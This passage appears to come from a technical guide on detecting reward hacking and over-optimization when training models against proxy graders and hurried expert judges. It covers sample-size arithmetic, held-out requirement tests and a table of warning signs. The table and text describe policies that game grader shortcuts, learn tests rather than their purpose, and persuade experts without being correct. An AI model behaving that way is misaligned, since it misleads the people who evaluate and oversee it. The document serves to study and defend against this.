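The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is still a fair warning about training in which neither the policy nor the judge has enough information to get the answer right. An expert who has three minutes to judge a long legal memo is in much the same position as the study's evaluators, and is in effect another proxy. The developer can fix this by giving the expert the source material and enough time, at least for a random subset of memos. The careful verdicts can then be used to correct the hurried ones,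 just as expert scores correct proxy scores.

Testing the expert also helps. The developer can mix in outputs known to be wrong, taken from an early and a late checkpoint, and count how many the expert approves. About 30 outputs from each checkpoint are enough to detect a rise in the approval rate from 40% to 65% at two standard errors.

### Testing requirements the policy was not trained on

An average score can hide a failure, because better formatting can offset more invented facts. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose splitting what the developer wants into many separate requirements, which they call proxies. Each has its own measure of failure, kind of prompt and maximum acceptable failure rate, and doing better than required on one can't make up for failing another. The developer trains on some requirements and tests on new ones drawn from the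 same source. The *misalignment gap* is how much worse the policy does across the population of requirements than on the ones used in training.

With their simplest method, estimating that gap to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 outputs. A more efficient method needs fewer outputs, but they prove that in the worst case the number of requirements must grow with the square of the desired precision.

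A pass-or-fail check takes far fewer judgments. The developer draws 60 new requirements, tests each on nine outputs, and accepts the policy only if it passes all 60. This takes 540 judgments, and programs could make some of them. If the policy violates more than a tenth of all requirements by over 20 percentage points, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good policy can fail by chance when its failure rate is close to the limit.

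The guarantee covers only requirements like those in the source the developer drew from. If nobody thought to include a requirement about invented citations, 60 passes are no evidence that the policy avoids them. A developer who uses the results to choose or adjust the policy also needs new requirements for the next test.

The table matches the warning signs from these checks with their likely causes and the most useful responses.

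| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy average rises while the corrected expert average falls | Over-optimization | Return to an earlier checkpoint and update the proxy with expert judgments of recent outputs |
| Both averages rise, but the gap between them widens | The policy is moving toward outputs the proxy overrates | Check more often, and have the expert read the outputs with the largest gaps |
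| The advantage correlation falls toward zero | The proxy can no longer rank the current policy's outputs | Stop training and refresh the proxy |
| The correlation is positive but the expert average falls | Large losses on a few prompts, or too few labels | Compute the average product and examine the worst prompts |
| Raw scores correlate but advantages do not | The proxy recognizes easy prompts, not good responses | Collect expert comparisons of responses to the same prompt |
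| Features for length, caveats or refusals add unusually many points on hacked outputs | A shortcut in the proxy | Penalize those features, then check that honest long or cautious answers still score well |
| The policy gives nearly the same answer to every question | Missing or shortened inputs | Read exactly what the policy and the grader receive |
| Expert approval rises but verified correctness does not | The policy has learned to persuade the expert | Give the expert sources and more time, and mix in outputs known to be wrong |
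| The policy passes the training requirements but fails new ones | It has learned the tests and not their purpose | Add the failed requirements to training and draw new ones for the next test |
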